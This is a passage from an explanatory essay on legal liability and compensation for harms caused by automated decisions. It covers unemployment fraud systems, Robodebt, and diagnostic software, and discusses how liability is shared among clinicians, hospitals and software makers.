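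InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K* reports a settlement with four claimants who sued the contractors directly. They received an average of $45,000 each, far more than in the main settlement. Four settlements are too few to suggest that other claimants would have done as well, and most could not have afforded to sue.

### Limits on suing the state

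Governments often have legal protection that private companies lack. In the first Robodebt case, the judge doubted that the state owed recipients a duty of care, which a negligence claim requires. Recipients had a much stronger claim to recover their own money, but a refund did little for somebody whose main loss was a year of anxiety.

The Michigan Supreme Court was more generous in 2022, ruling by four votes to three that people can claim damages when the state violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. Bauserman had got his money back, but the court did not consider the existing procedures an adequate remedy for the state taking it without a fair hearing. Two of the dissenting judges argued that the constitution allows only the legislature to create new grounds for suing, including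 this one. In the same year the US Supreme Court almost eliminated comparable claims under the federal Constitution, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022).

Some limits on claims for damages are sensible, because a government that owed damages for every reversed decision might stop making difficult ones. But a short filing deadline is a poor limit for automated decisions, because software repeats its mistakes and people may take years to recognise that thousands of separate refusals have the same cause. The filing period should start when the agency tells people about the fault, which would also remove the agency's incentive to keep quiet.

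### Clinicians, hospitals and software makers

In health care, a patient harmed by a wrong decision may have a claim against the clinician, the hospital or the maker of the software. A clinician is usually liable for negligence, meaning failure to act as a reasonably competent colleague would have. Neither following nor ignoring the software's advice is a complete defence. A hospital is generally responsible for its employees' negligence and can also be at fault itself, for example if it chose an unsuitable threshold or never checked the software's accuracy. The maker may be liable if the software was defective or if the maker exaggerated what it could do.

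In practice the clinician often doesn't pay personally. In England, state-backed schemes pay for negligence by NHS staff. If a hospital lets software discharge a patient with no clinician involved, the dispute is likely to be between the hospital and the software's maker. Suppose a court awards $1 million and holds the hospital 60% responsible and the maker 40%. Under joint liability, the patient can collect everything from the hospital, which then has to recover the maker's share from the maker. If each is liable only for its own share and the maker is bankrupt, the patient gets $600,000.

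Suing software makers has been difficult, partly because courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In the United States, federal law also blocks many lawsuits over devices that passed the most rigorous official review, although most AI devices have gone through a lighter process that protects their makers less. A new EU directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes one excessively hard to prove. The directive covers injuries but not purely financial losses like Joan's, so it could help a patient whose cancer a program missed.

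Liability can also lengthen queues. If a radiologist disagrees with software that flagged an X-ray and the patient turns out to have cancer, the record will look damaging in court. The radiologist's safest course is to send everyone the software flags for a CT scan. Most such disagreements in LungIMPACT needed no action, so this would mostly add healthy people to the queue that was already delaying diagnosis. A hospital can reduce this pressure by agreeing in advance when staff may overrule a flag and defending those who follow the agreement.

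Many missed diagnoses involve no negligence or defect. On the earlier estimate, DERM alone would miss about 30 cancers in 10,000 urgent referrals even when working as its maker promised. Under ordinary negligence law, those patients may well get no compensation. Sweden and New Zealand compensate many treatment injuries without proof of negligence, although patients must meet other conditions. A health service that accepts a known number of missed cancers to shorten its queue has a strong reason to do the same, because it made that choice on the patients' behalf.
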